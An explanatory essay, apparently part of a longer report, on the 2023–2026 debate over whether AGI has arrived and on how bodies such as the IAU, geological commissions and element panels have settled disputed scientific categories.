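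| Labour substitution | Economists who want to see effects outside the laboratory | Companies cut jobs for many reasons | Firms in many industries replace most roles with AI and still do without people years later |
| Learning on the job | Researchers who think AI lacks lasting memory | Keeping notes isn't real learning | AI improves as much as new employees over six months and uses what it learned in a different job |

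## How scientists responded to claims that AGI has arrived

Since 2023 several scientists and company leaders have said that AGI already exists, and each time other scientists have rejected the claim. The two sides argue mostly about what general intelligence is, and less often about what the systems can do. AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but the best-known people on each side still hold much the same views.

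### The first claims

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they showed that the model could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and took this as a form of general intelligence. François Chollet had objected to treating skill as intelligence in 2019, and his objection applied to this claim too.

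Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further that October in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, so it was general-purpose in a way earlier machines were not. Later computers were far better without being any more general. On this view, a language model can be bad at many things and still be the first AGI.

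Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, and that people would recognise the models of the time as the first AGI "decades from now". If that means at least two decades, recognition would come in 2043 or later, after the 2040 deadline. But they may have meant only that the verdict would last, and better models could bring recognition forward.

Gary Marcus responded within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He placed the claim in a long line of premature ones, going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

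### The case made in Nature

The most careful argument that AGI exists appeared in February 2026, as an opinion article that Nature had invited. Its authors were Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist; Leon Bergen, a linguist; and David Danks, who works on data science and ethics. Erika Johnson, in a University of California account of the article, quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

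Chen and colleagues describe general intelligence as having enough breadth and depth of ability, meaning competence in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and doing well in them. They don't say exactly how much is enough, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think people can still recognise clear cases, for example that a human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

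They also argue that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour and should judge machines the same way. No single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
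| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not necessary, since few humans meet it |

The argument's strength is that it holds machines to the same standard as people. Nobody would deny that a person who had done everything in the expert tier had general intelligence. However, the same results are weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine, because language models often have one ability but lack another that accompanies it in people.

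### Which human traits are inessential

Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. They then reject several narrower requirements. In the comments at Daily Nous, philosophers objected to most of these arguments.

The article argues that general intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. Daniel Story objected that the article begins with the usual definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later calls it a bias to expect AGI to do tasks that involve moving around. Will Conner added that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious argument for embodiment is about learning from feedback,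 which the Hawking example doesn't address.

Language models usually act only when a user gives them a task, rather than setting goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never spoke first. Conner disagreed because forming new goals in a new situation may be part of what makes intelligence general.

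Chollet, who ties intelligence to efficient learning, would say that a chess master who took one year to reach that level is more intelligent than one who took ten. Pointing out that the two play equally well doesn't answer him, because it persuades only someone who already thinks that intelligence is about what a system can do and not about how it learned to do it.

Critics say language models have no inner model of the world. In response, the article argues that to have one, a system needs only to be able to say what would happen under different circumstances. Ali Hasan pointed out that this conflicts with John Searle's argument that a system could give all the right answers without understanding any of them.

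*Freedom from errors.* People confidently assert false memories, so inventing facts can't disqualify a machine as AGI. One commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. This objection is about ability, so developers could answer it by building models that accurately signal their uncertainty.

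### The published replies

In a letter in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objected to judging people and machines by the same evidence. Vannacci argued that we have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in humans, because nobody fully understands how human minds work, but that we do have one for a language model, because engineers built it to predict the next piece of text. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

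No machine is likely to pass that test, because every machine has a mechanism that accounts for its behaviour. Presumably the brain does too. Knowing that a model predicts text also explains very little about how it finds a proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a mathematician finds one. Bergen told Erika Johnson that the field lacks a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

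Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a stronger version of the objection at Daily Nous. He argued that a huge table listing a good reply to every possible message would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent, so good behaviour can't be enough. He concluded that people should also consider how a system came about and how it works. In his view, they would be right to be more impressed by the same behaviour in an alien, because it would have evolved much as humans did.

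The usual response is that such a table couldn't exist. To cover every message of 1,000 characters, written with 30 symbols, it would need

30^1000 ≈ 10^1477

entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A system small enough to build has to work out its replies instead of looking them up, and many people would say that this is where intelligence comes in. Maudlin replies that the size is beside the point. In Maudlin's view, language models show that an unintelligent system with good output can be far smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. When another commenter asked whether any performance could ever be good enough on its own, Maudlin said no.

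Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied in Nature and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that AGI has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues could declare success only by weakening the definition. It also makes factual claims, for example that the models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

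Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer, even if the material included a warning that it was uncertain. Counting only correct verdicts would not have revealed this difference.

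Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A small effect could mean that AI isn't very capable, but it could also mean that companies adopt it slowly.

Other critics doubted that the question was worth asking. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accepts that the models are useful and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Salvaggio thinks the difference matters for most other uses of language. Engineers built the models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat that text as evidence of thought. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, calls human-level intelligence a mixed collection of abilities and concludes that AI has it in one sense and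 lacks it in another.

The article also had supporters. Martin Peterson, another commenter at Daily Nous, found it convincing on the whole. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, praised it but added two qualifications. "Jagged" means that the models reach expert level in many tasks but not in others, and "operational" means judging them by what they do. A critic could accept that description and still deny that AGI has arrived.

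### What happened in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In a remark quoted in *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026), he left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

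Three days later, Jensen Huang dropped the qualifications and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

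Huang had already made such an announcement in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* His criterion then was whether an AI could create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post didn't mention this criterion. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra might be able to build such a company in theory, but that this was hypothetical until someone saw it happen.

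Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The AGI Society found none, while The Next Web says he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". But that phrase sets no threshold. Rebecca Johnson, the AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

OpenAI was more cautious than Brockman. Its official launch posts listed test scores and didn't mention AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and arguing that no laboratory could safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He evidently thought the technology was powerful enough to be dangerous, whether or not it was AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

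The scientists who responded rejected the claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh doubted Astra's abilities, and told Information Age that even an eight-year-old could surely do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson didn't dispute its abilities but said that no definition was stable enough to judge them against, and that a high score on a test "cannot by itself establish" a different category of intelligence. By that reasoning, nobody could show whether Astra was AGI.

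According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, which is a good reason not to treat his announcement as evidence, but it doesn't show that the announcement was false.

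Forrester, a consultancy, in turn accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the psychometric definition of AGI, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which few humans could do. The charge is only partly fair. Someone who endorses two standards can always apply whichever one a system fails, but Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list before the psychometric definition came out, and long before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test in response to the model.

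Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it needed three hours of supervision to do it. This is weak evidence about Astra, which is a different model. He also noted that real interest rates had barely moved when Astra was released, though they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. That suggests investors didn't expect explosive economic growth, but they could believe a machine was generally intelligent and still expect companies to be slow to use it.

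Some of the people who had popularised the term AGI were also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what Goertzel could do alone. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, set a much higher standard than matching people. He thought a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned much better.

### What the autumn's proofs changed

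In the months after Astra's release, AI produced proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and of the Riemann hypothesis. These results undermine some of the arguments that critics made earlier in the year.

In February 2026, a reader commenting on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that language models can fill in gaps between things they have seen but can't go beyond them. The reader gave original proofs as an example of what the models couldn't do, and saw no reason to expect that to change. Nine months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had made a milder claim, that the open problems AI had solved by then were sometimes obscure and that it mostly recombined known techniques. Obscurity can't explain the new results, since mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis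 since 1859. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not whether Claude used new ideas to find it.

The proofs also strengthen the case made by Chen and colleagues, who did not require AI to reach their superhuman tier, since few people make revolutionary discoveries. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could reasonably count as reaching that tier, though a sceptic could give some of the credit to the mathematician who guided part of the work.

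The results matter less to anyone who objected on other grounds. Walsh's eight-year-old may still be able to do simple things that the best models can't. Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that when Astra came out, Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, identified invention as the main remaining gap. Proving a conjecture that someone else stated more than a century ago doesn't require a model to decide what to investigate.

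### Which disagreements could end

Better AI could answer some of the objections, while others would remain however good it became.

| Objection | Who raised it | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is unreliable outside tests | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Dependable work in unfamiliar settings |
| It fails at things a child can do | Walsh | A long, unsuccessful search for such failures |
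| It needs far too much data | Bach | A system that learns from much less |
| There is no stable definition | Rebecca Johnson | An agreed way to measure AGI |
| A known mechanism explains its behaviour | Vannacci | Probably nothing |
| Output alone can't show intelligence | Maudlin | Evidence about how the system works, if anything |
| The speaker profits from the claim | Marcus | The same claim from independent scientists |

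The objections in the first three rows are mainly about what AI can do, and could weaken by 2040. The financial objection should be the easiest to answer, because Chen and colleagues, who didn't sell chips or models, had already made a similar claim. Nature's readers still disputed it, even without that conflict of interest.

People can also hold several objections at once. Marcus has argued that the systems are unreliable, that others have changed the definition and that Huang has a financial interest. Even if AI became perfectly reliable, Marcus could still reject particular claims for the other two reasons. A survey that asked only whether AGI exists would group Marcus, Maudlin and Rebecca Johnson together as sceptics, although a better model might persuade only one of them.

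### Who has changed their mind

In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas told Musser, essentially repeating the 2023 argument, that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters language can attempt almost any task. Agüera y Arcas already considered the 2023 models AGI, so better ones gave no reason to reconsider. Marcus has hardly changed position either, and the 2023 and 2026 replies have nearly the same title. The models' improvement could have changed Marcus's mind, but Marcus still considers them too unreliable to count as AGI.

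Less prominent people may be more willing to change their minds. One commenter at Leiter Reports, who works on computer vision, was reluctant to say that language models aren't intelligent, because they had already done things that once seemed to require human intelligence. The commenter still suspected that the models were near their limits, but had been wrong about the field before and no longer trusted such predictions. The commenter had become less sure of these doubts without coming to believe that AGI had arrived. If many researchers are changing their minds in the same way, public arguments between committed opponents are unlikely to show it.

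### Why the quotations can't be counted

The published reactions don't show what share of scientists think AGI exists. Information Age ran the headline "Experts disagree" above interviews with two Australian academics, both sceptical of OpenAI. If 90% of a field of 1,000 researchers accepted that AGI had arrived, a journalist could still interview two of the 100 who didn't. Likewise, four authors in Nature can't show that the claim has wide support.

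Comment threads are no better as a measure of opinion. At Leiter Reports, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini began by saying that language models had been at human-level intelligence for more than two years. The next person wrote, "No, of course not. For god's sake." The blog's editor then announced that only comments with arguments would appear, which improved the discussion but removed the simple answers a reader might have counted.

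The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives indirect evidence that most of its expert panel did not think AGI had already arrived. In spring 2026, the median expert expected a majority of the panel to agree in 2050, if ever, that AGI exists. Panelists would have given a much earlier date if most of them had thought that AGI already existed and had known that their colleagues agreed. However, the institute's definition was very strict. A panelist could deny that AGI exists under that definition and still accept Chen and colleagues' claim, so a poll on whether AGI exists now would need to ask about both.

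## How other sciences settled disputed categories

Astronomers, geologists and chemists have settled what counts as a planet, an epoch or a new element by leaving the decision to a body their field already recognised. AI research has no such body. Rulings in other fields set the official category but didn't always end the argument, so an official declaration that AGI exists wouldn't amount to a scientific consensus. Researchers can measure agreement more directly, using citations, published papers or polls, though each method has problems when applied to AGI.

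### Measuring agreement from citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman described a way to detect consensus without reading any papers in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). It has five steps:

1. Search a database for papers on the question.
2. Map which papers cite which, a few years at a time.
3. Have an algorithm sort the papers into groups that mostly cite their own members.
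4. Calculate how sharply the groups divide, a quantity called modularity, and adjust it for the size of the literature.
5. Repeat this for later years and look for a fall to a low level that lasts.

Modularity is the share of citations that stay within a camp, minus the share that would do so by chance. Suppose a field has two camps of equal size. If people cited at random, half the citations would stay within a camp. If 90% stay within a camp, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the camps merge until 55% do, it falls to 0.05.

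According to The Conversation, climate change researchers settled the main question in the early 1990s and moved on to narrower ones, while the debate about smoking and cancer repeatedly intensified and subsided for decades. Tobacco companies prolonged that debate by funding biased studies that were good enough to publish. AI companies also publish research on a question in which they have a financial interest, though they would usually gain from a finding that AGI has been achieved.

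The method can't show what a field has agreed on. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) applied it to 19,430 publications and found that division was sharp until the mid-1980s, fell steeply over about ten years and stayed low afterwards. To learn what researchers agreed on, adams and Light then had to read the most-cited papers, which showed a consensus that the children of same-sex couples fared no differently from others.

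If researchers on AGI took equally long to converge and started in 2032, the citations wouldn't show a consensus until about 2042. Finding the relevant work would also be hard, because many relevant papers never use the term AGI, companies publish some of their most important results on their own websites, and "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a US tax term.

A more serious problem is that people cite work they reject. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark argued that the method has little value unless it separates favourable citations from hostile ones. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that the critics had misunderstood what the groups were for, and that sorting citations would require the expert judgement the method was meant to avoid. The critics' worry seems justified for AGI. Both sides cite Turing, Chollet and the same few claims that AGI has arrived,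 so the map could make a divided field look united.

Language models could instead gauge consensus by reading the papers. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) tried this on high-temperature superconductivity, whose mechanism physicists still dispute. The models traced which explanations, evidence and materials went together, and how beliefs changed over time. But even the researchers found it extremely hard to agree fully on how to interpret the literature, and they warn that the method can't decide between competing theories.

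### Counting papers and asking climate scientists

Human-caused climate change is probably the most thoroughly measured consensus in science. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts on global climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing it. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues rated 11,944 abstracts and reported that 97% of those taking a position agreed that humans were causing global warming. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, lists nine such studies and says they reached very similar results with slightly different methods.

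The famous 97% leaves out most of the papers. In Cook's study, 32.6% of abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and the other 66.4% took no position. The calculation is

32.6 / (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 97%

Leaving out papers without a stated position is reasonable for climate change, since someone studying clouds has no need to restate the cause of global warming. Such papers would be much harder to interpret for AGI. A 2038 paper that never mentions the term might come from someone who takes AGI's existence for granted, denies it exists or thinks the word is useless.

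Surveys avoid this problem by asking scientists directly. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82% of 3,146 earth scientists thought human activity contributed significantly to changing temperatures. Among specialists who mostly published on climate, 75 of 77 (97%) agreed. A 2021 survey by Krista Myers and colleagues found 91% agreement among 2,780 earth scientists and nearly 99% among the climate experts.

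Agreement that rises with expertise is good evidence that a consensus is based on knowledge of the subject. This pattern would be hard to check for with AGI because the experts are spread across several fields.

### Why an easy question missed 95%

In the 2023 survey about COVID-19, even the claim that a virus causes the disease fell short of Peter Vickers's 95% threshold. Only 93.2% of scientists agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt.

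Vickers and colleagues suggest that some of the 7% of scientists probably chose "neutral" to avoid answering and that others think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, so these scientists did not necessarily blame something else. One participant explained that a virus triggered the disease but that many things caused it, including lifestyle.

In Argentina, only 78% of scientists at the main public research institution agreed at first. When the researchers asked again in Spanish whether "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes the disease, 142 of the 143 who replied agreed. If wording can change the result by about 20 points on a question about a virus, it could surely do so on a question about AGI.

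Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each result with a baseline from the same kind of poll instead of requiring a fixed percentage. If 88% of scientists said AGI existed, the result would be 7 points short of the 95% threshold but only about 5 points short of the agreement about COVID-19.

In an earlier pilot in June 2022, according to Coda Story, Vickers asked scientists at Durham University whether colours exist only in people's minds. Vickers expected a consensus, but the scientists argued about what the question meant, and the data were nearly worthless. Nobody disagreed about the physics of how light reflects from grass. A poll that asked only "Does AGI exist?" could easily have the same problem.

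A useful poll on AGI would need questions about specific abilities and definitions, as well as about AGI itself, to separate disputes about facts from disputes about words. It would also need to include the fields and the industry scientists that the 2023 survey left out, perhaps by reaching them through professional societies.

Polling scientists about AGI would not be very difficult. By late 2023 Vickers's network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, and Times Higher Education's *‘Institute for scientific facts’ aims to smash fake news* reports that he hopes to poll up to 100,000 at a time. The 2023 survey took a month and needed about ten seconds of each person's time. Someone could repeat a similar poll on AGI every year until 2040, and the trend would be more informative than any single result.

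James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, told Coda Story that science is not "a flat structure where people vote". He said a scientific institution that wants to take a position usually appoints a subcommittee to write a report. Three well-known disputes about categories show how well committees settle them.

### The vote on planets

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) has named objects in space since the early 20th century, but until 2006 it had no formal definition of a planet. It needed one after July 2005, when astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. Either Eris was the tenth planet or Pluto's status was in doubt.

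One IAU working group failed to agree on a definition. A second committee proposed in August 2006 that any round body orbiting the Sun should count, unless it was a moon, which would have raised the number of planets to 12. Many astronomers objected, and eight days later the members at a meeting in Prague adopted a stricter definition. A planet in the solar system must:

- orbit the Sun;
- be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round;
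- have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The definition passed by such a clear majority that nobody counted the votes. Another resolution, on Pluto's status as a dwarf planet, passed by 237 votes to 157. About 420 members took part, less than 5% of the union.

Textbooks soon listed eight planets, but the dispute didn't end. About 300 scientists signed a petition saying they wouldn't use the new definition, and some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet because they classify worlds by their geology rather than their orbits. The two sides agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit but disagree about which of those facts should define a planet.

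### The Anthropocene

In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed that humans had changed the Earth so much that a new epoch, the Anthropocene, had begun. Geologists have strict rules for adding an epoch to their official timescale. An epoch's supporters must choose a layer of rock, sediment or ice with a marker that geologists can find worldwide.

A working group started on the question in 2009. It eventually chose the mud at the bottom of Crawford Lake in Canada, where plutonium from nuclear tests marks the early 1950s. The proposal then needed at least 60% support at several levels of the geological hierarchy. It failed at the first level in March 2024, when a subcommission of the International Commission on Stratigraphy rejected it by 12 votes to 4. The commission's parent body, the International Union of Geological Sciences, upheld the result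 later that month, although the subcommission's chair had challenged how the vote was run.

The opponents mostly accepted that humans had transformed the planet. Many thought an epoch beginning in the 1950s was far too short and ignored thousands of years of farming and forest clearance. The union said people would keep using "Anthropocene" as an informal term. An official body could likewise refuse to recognise AGI while most scientists used the word for systems in everyday use.

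### New chemical elements

Chemists and physicists have a procedure for confirming new elements, which looks much more like recognising AGI because it decides whether something new exists. For decades, laboratories in the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany argued over who had made the heaviest elements first. In 1985 the international unions of chemistry and physics (IUPAC and IUPAP) appointed a joint group to settle it. The group published its criteria in 1991 and its verdicts in 1993. The argument over names lasted until 1997.

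Under those criteria, a laboratory has discovered an element when experiments show beyond reasonable doubt that a nucleus with a new number of protons has existed for at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A small panel of experts reviews the published evidence and writes a report. The wider membership doesn't vote on whether the element exists.

Recognition can be slow even with such a precise criterion. Researchers at Japan's RIKEN institute first detected an atom of element 113, now called nihonium, in July 2004. They produced two more by 2012, and the unions recognised the discovery in December 2015.

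Some of that caution is sensible. In 1999 a laboratory in Berkeley, California, announced that it had made element 118, but other laboratories couldn't repeat the result. The Berkeley team withdrew the claim, and an investigation concluded that a team member had fabricated data. A Russian-American collaboration later made the element, and the unions recognised it in 2015. Some physicists criticised the reasoning behind the 2015 decisions, particularly for elements 115 and 117, and the unions have since revised their criteria. The dispute was about the strength of the evidence and who deserved credit, and hardly anyone now doubts that the elements exist.

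| | Planet | Anthropocene | New elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | IAU members at a meeting | Geological subcommission, upheld by its parent bodies | Joint panels of chemists and physicists |
| Criterion | Orbits the Sun, nearly round, cleared its orbit | A worldwide marker in a chosen layer | A nucleus with a new number of protons that lasts 10⁻¹⁴ seconds |
| Decision | Adopted by a clear majority | Rejected by 12 votes to 4 | Expert report |
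| Time taken | 13 months after the announcement of Eris | 15 years after the working group began | 11 years for nihonium |
| Continuing dissent | Yes, over the definition | Yes, and the term is still in use | Some, mostly over evidence and credit |

### What made the decisions work

The element panels have been the most successful at ending disputes. Their main advantage is that they had a written criterion before they judged the newest claims. Nobody in 2004 could change the definition of an element to include or exclude nihonium. Other laboratories could also try to repeat an experiment, and the panels didn't depend on the claimant's word.

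The astronomers had to choose a definition of "planet" while knowing which definitions would exclude Pluto. Researchers who choose a definition of AGI today have the same problem, because they know roughly which definitions current systems meet. A committee could reduce the problem by publishing a criterion now for systems that don't exist yet, but its members' opinions about whether AGI is near could still influence the criterion they choose.

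None of the three decisions required as much agreement as people usually mean by a scientific consensus. Among those who voted for or against, 60% supported the Pluto resolution and 75% opposed the Anthropocene proposal. The decisions took effect because most astronomers and geologists agreed on who should decide, which is easier than agreeing on the answer. Most were willing to use the official categories, including many who would have voted the other way.

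AI researchers have less reason to accept an official decision than geologists or chemists do. Geologists need a common timescale to compare rocks from different continents, and chemists need one periodic table, but an AI researcher can train and test a model without knowing whether it is officially AGI. Much more money also depends on the decision about AGI, although the laboratories that made new elements cared about prestige and funding too.

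AI also changes much faster than planets or rocks. A committee that took 15 years to rule on GPT-6 would finish long after people had stopped using it. If the committee repeatedly revised its criterion to keep up, critics would accuse it of moving the goalposts.

### Who could rule on AGI

Several organisations could plausibly issue a judgement, but none has the standing of the IAU. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its job is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel could discuss AGI there, but its mandate doesn't include certifying that a system has achieved it.

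The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has a similar role. It reviews evidence on the capabilities and risks of "general-purpose AI", with advice from experts nominated by about 30 governments. Its 2024 interim edition distinguished general-purpose AI from AGI, which it described as a potential future system. This implied that AGI had not yet been achieved, but the report has no procedure for deciding when it has been.

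Professional societies are closer to the researchers whose agreement matters. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has already surveyed researchers about whether current methods will lead to AGI, and could ask them whether AGI exists. But it has no recognised power to decide the question for its own field, let alone for psychology or philosophy. The AGI Society already evaluates claims of AGI, but sceptics might doubt its neutrality because it is named after AGI.

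A 2022 vocabulary standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC already defines AGI as a type of AI system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. Today's chatbots arguably meet that definition, yet people on both sides of the debate rarely mention the standard. An official definition evidently has little effect when researchers haven't agreed to use it.

Aguilera Briones argues that governments need to be able to challenge, certify and revise definitions of AGI instead of adopting companies' definitions. In this view, a company's own definition is like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which would be suspect even if its technical content were good. Public institutions would have fewer conflicts of interest, but if several governments set up their own, there could be several official answers.

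The best model is probably a joint panel like the one for elements, with machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists and economists appointed by their own international bodies. The first elements panel took eight years to write its criteria and reach its verdicts. No AGI panel appears to be planned, but if one began work in 2028 and took as long, it would report in 2036, leaving four years for other scientists to accept or reject its conclusions.

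### The panel OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on

For a few months, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI provided for an independent panel to verify AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and some of its rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on AGI or on the panel's verdict:

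- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider for access to OpenAI's models through their programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

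Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue through 2032, even after AGI. The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members or what definition they would apply. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, again without describing either.

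The companies replaced these terms two months later. Under the agreement Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, subject to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

Neither company said in these announcements that it had abolished the panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers from the wording about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. Greg Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract supports this.

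The companies apparently found fixed dates more convenient than an expert judgement about AGI, understandably, since billions of dollars could have depended on a word they had struggled to define. OpenAI's leaders have also left their next goal undefined. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and say they will "define what that means" when the time comes.

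### Why a contract or a court couldn't settle it

Even if the panel had verified AGI, its verdict would not have been a scientific consensus. It would have decided whether a system met a definition that two companies had negotiated. Scientists outside the panel could have rejected that definition, especially if it still measured AGI by profits, as an earlier version reportedly did.

The verdict would still have been useful evidence if the panel had published its tests and reasoning. Independent experts with access to an unreleased model might learn things that no outsider could. Other scientists could then have checked the published work, as they do when a laboratory reports a new element.

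Courts could face the question too. In a lawsuit filed in February 2024, Elon Musk asked a California court to determine that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the court ruled. A judge would have had to interpret the word as the contract used it, which might differ from how any scientist used it.

American courts also rely on scientific agreement when they assess expert evidence. Adams and Light explain that federal judges consider, among other factors, whether the research has gained "widespread acceptance within a relevant scientific community". A court that asked this about AGI would look for a consensus among scientists, and its own ruling couldn't create one.

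Judges can also misread the state of a field. During a Supreme Court hearing on same-sex marriage in 2013, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harmed children. By Adams and Light's measure, researchers had reached a consensus more than ten years earlier.
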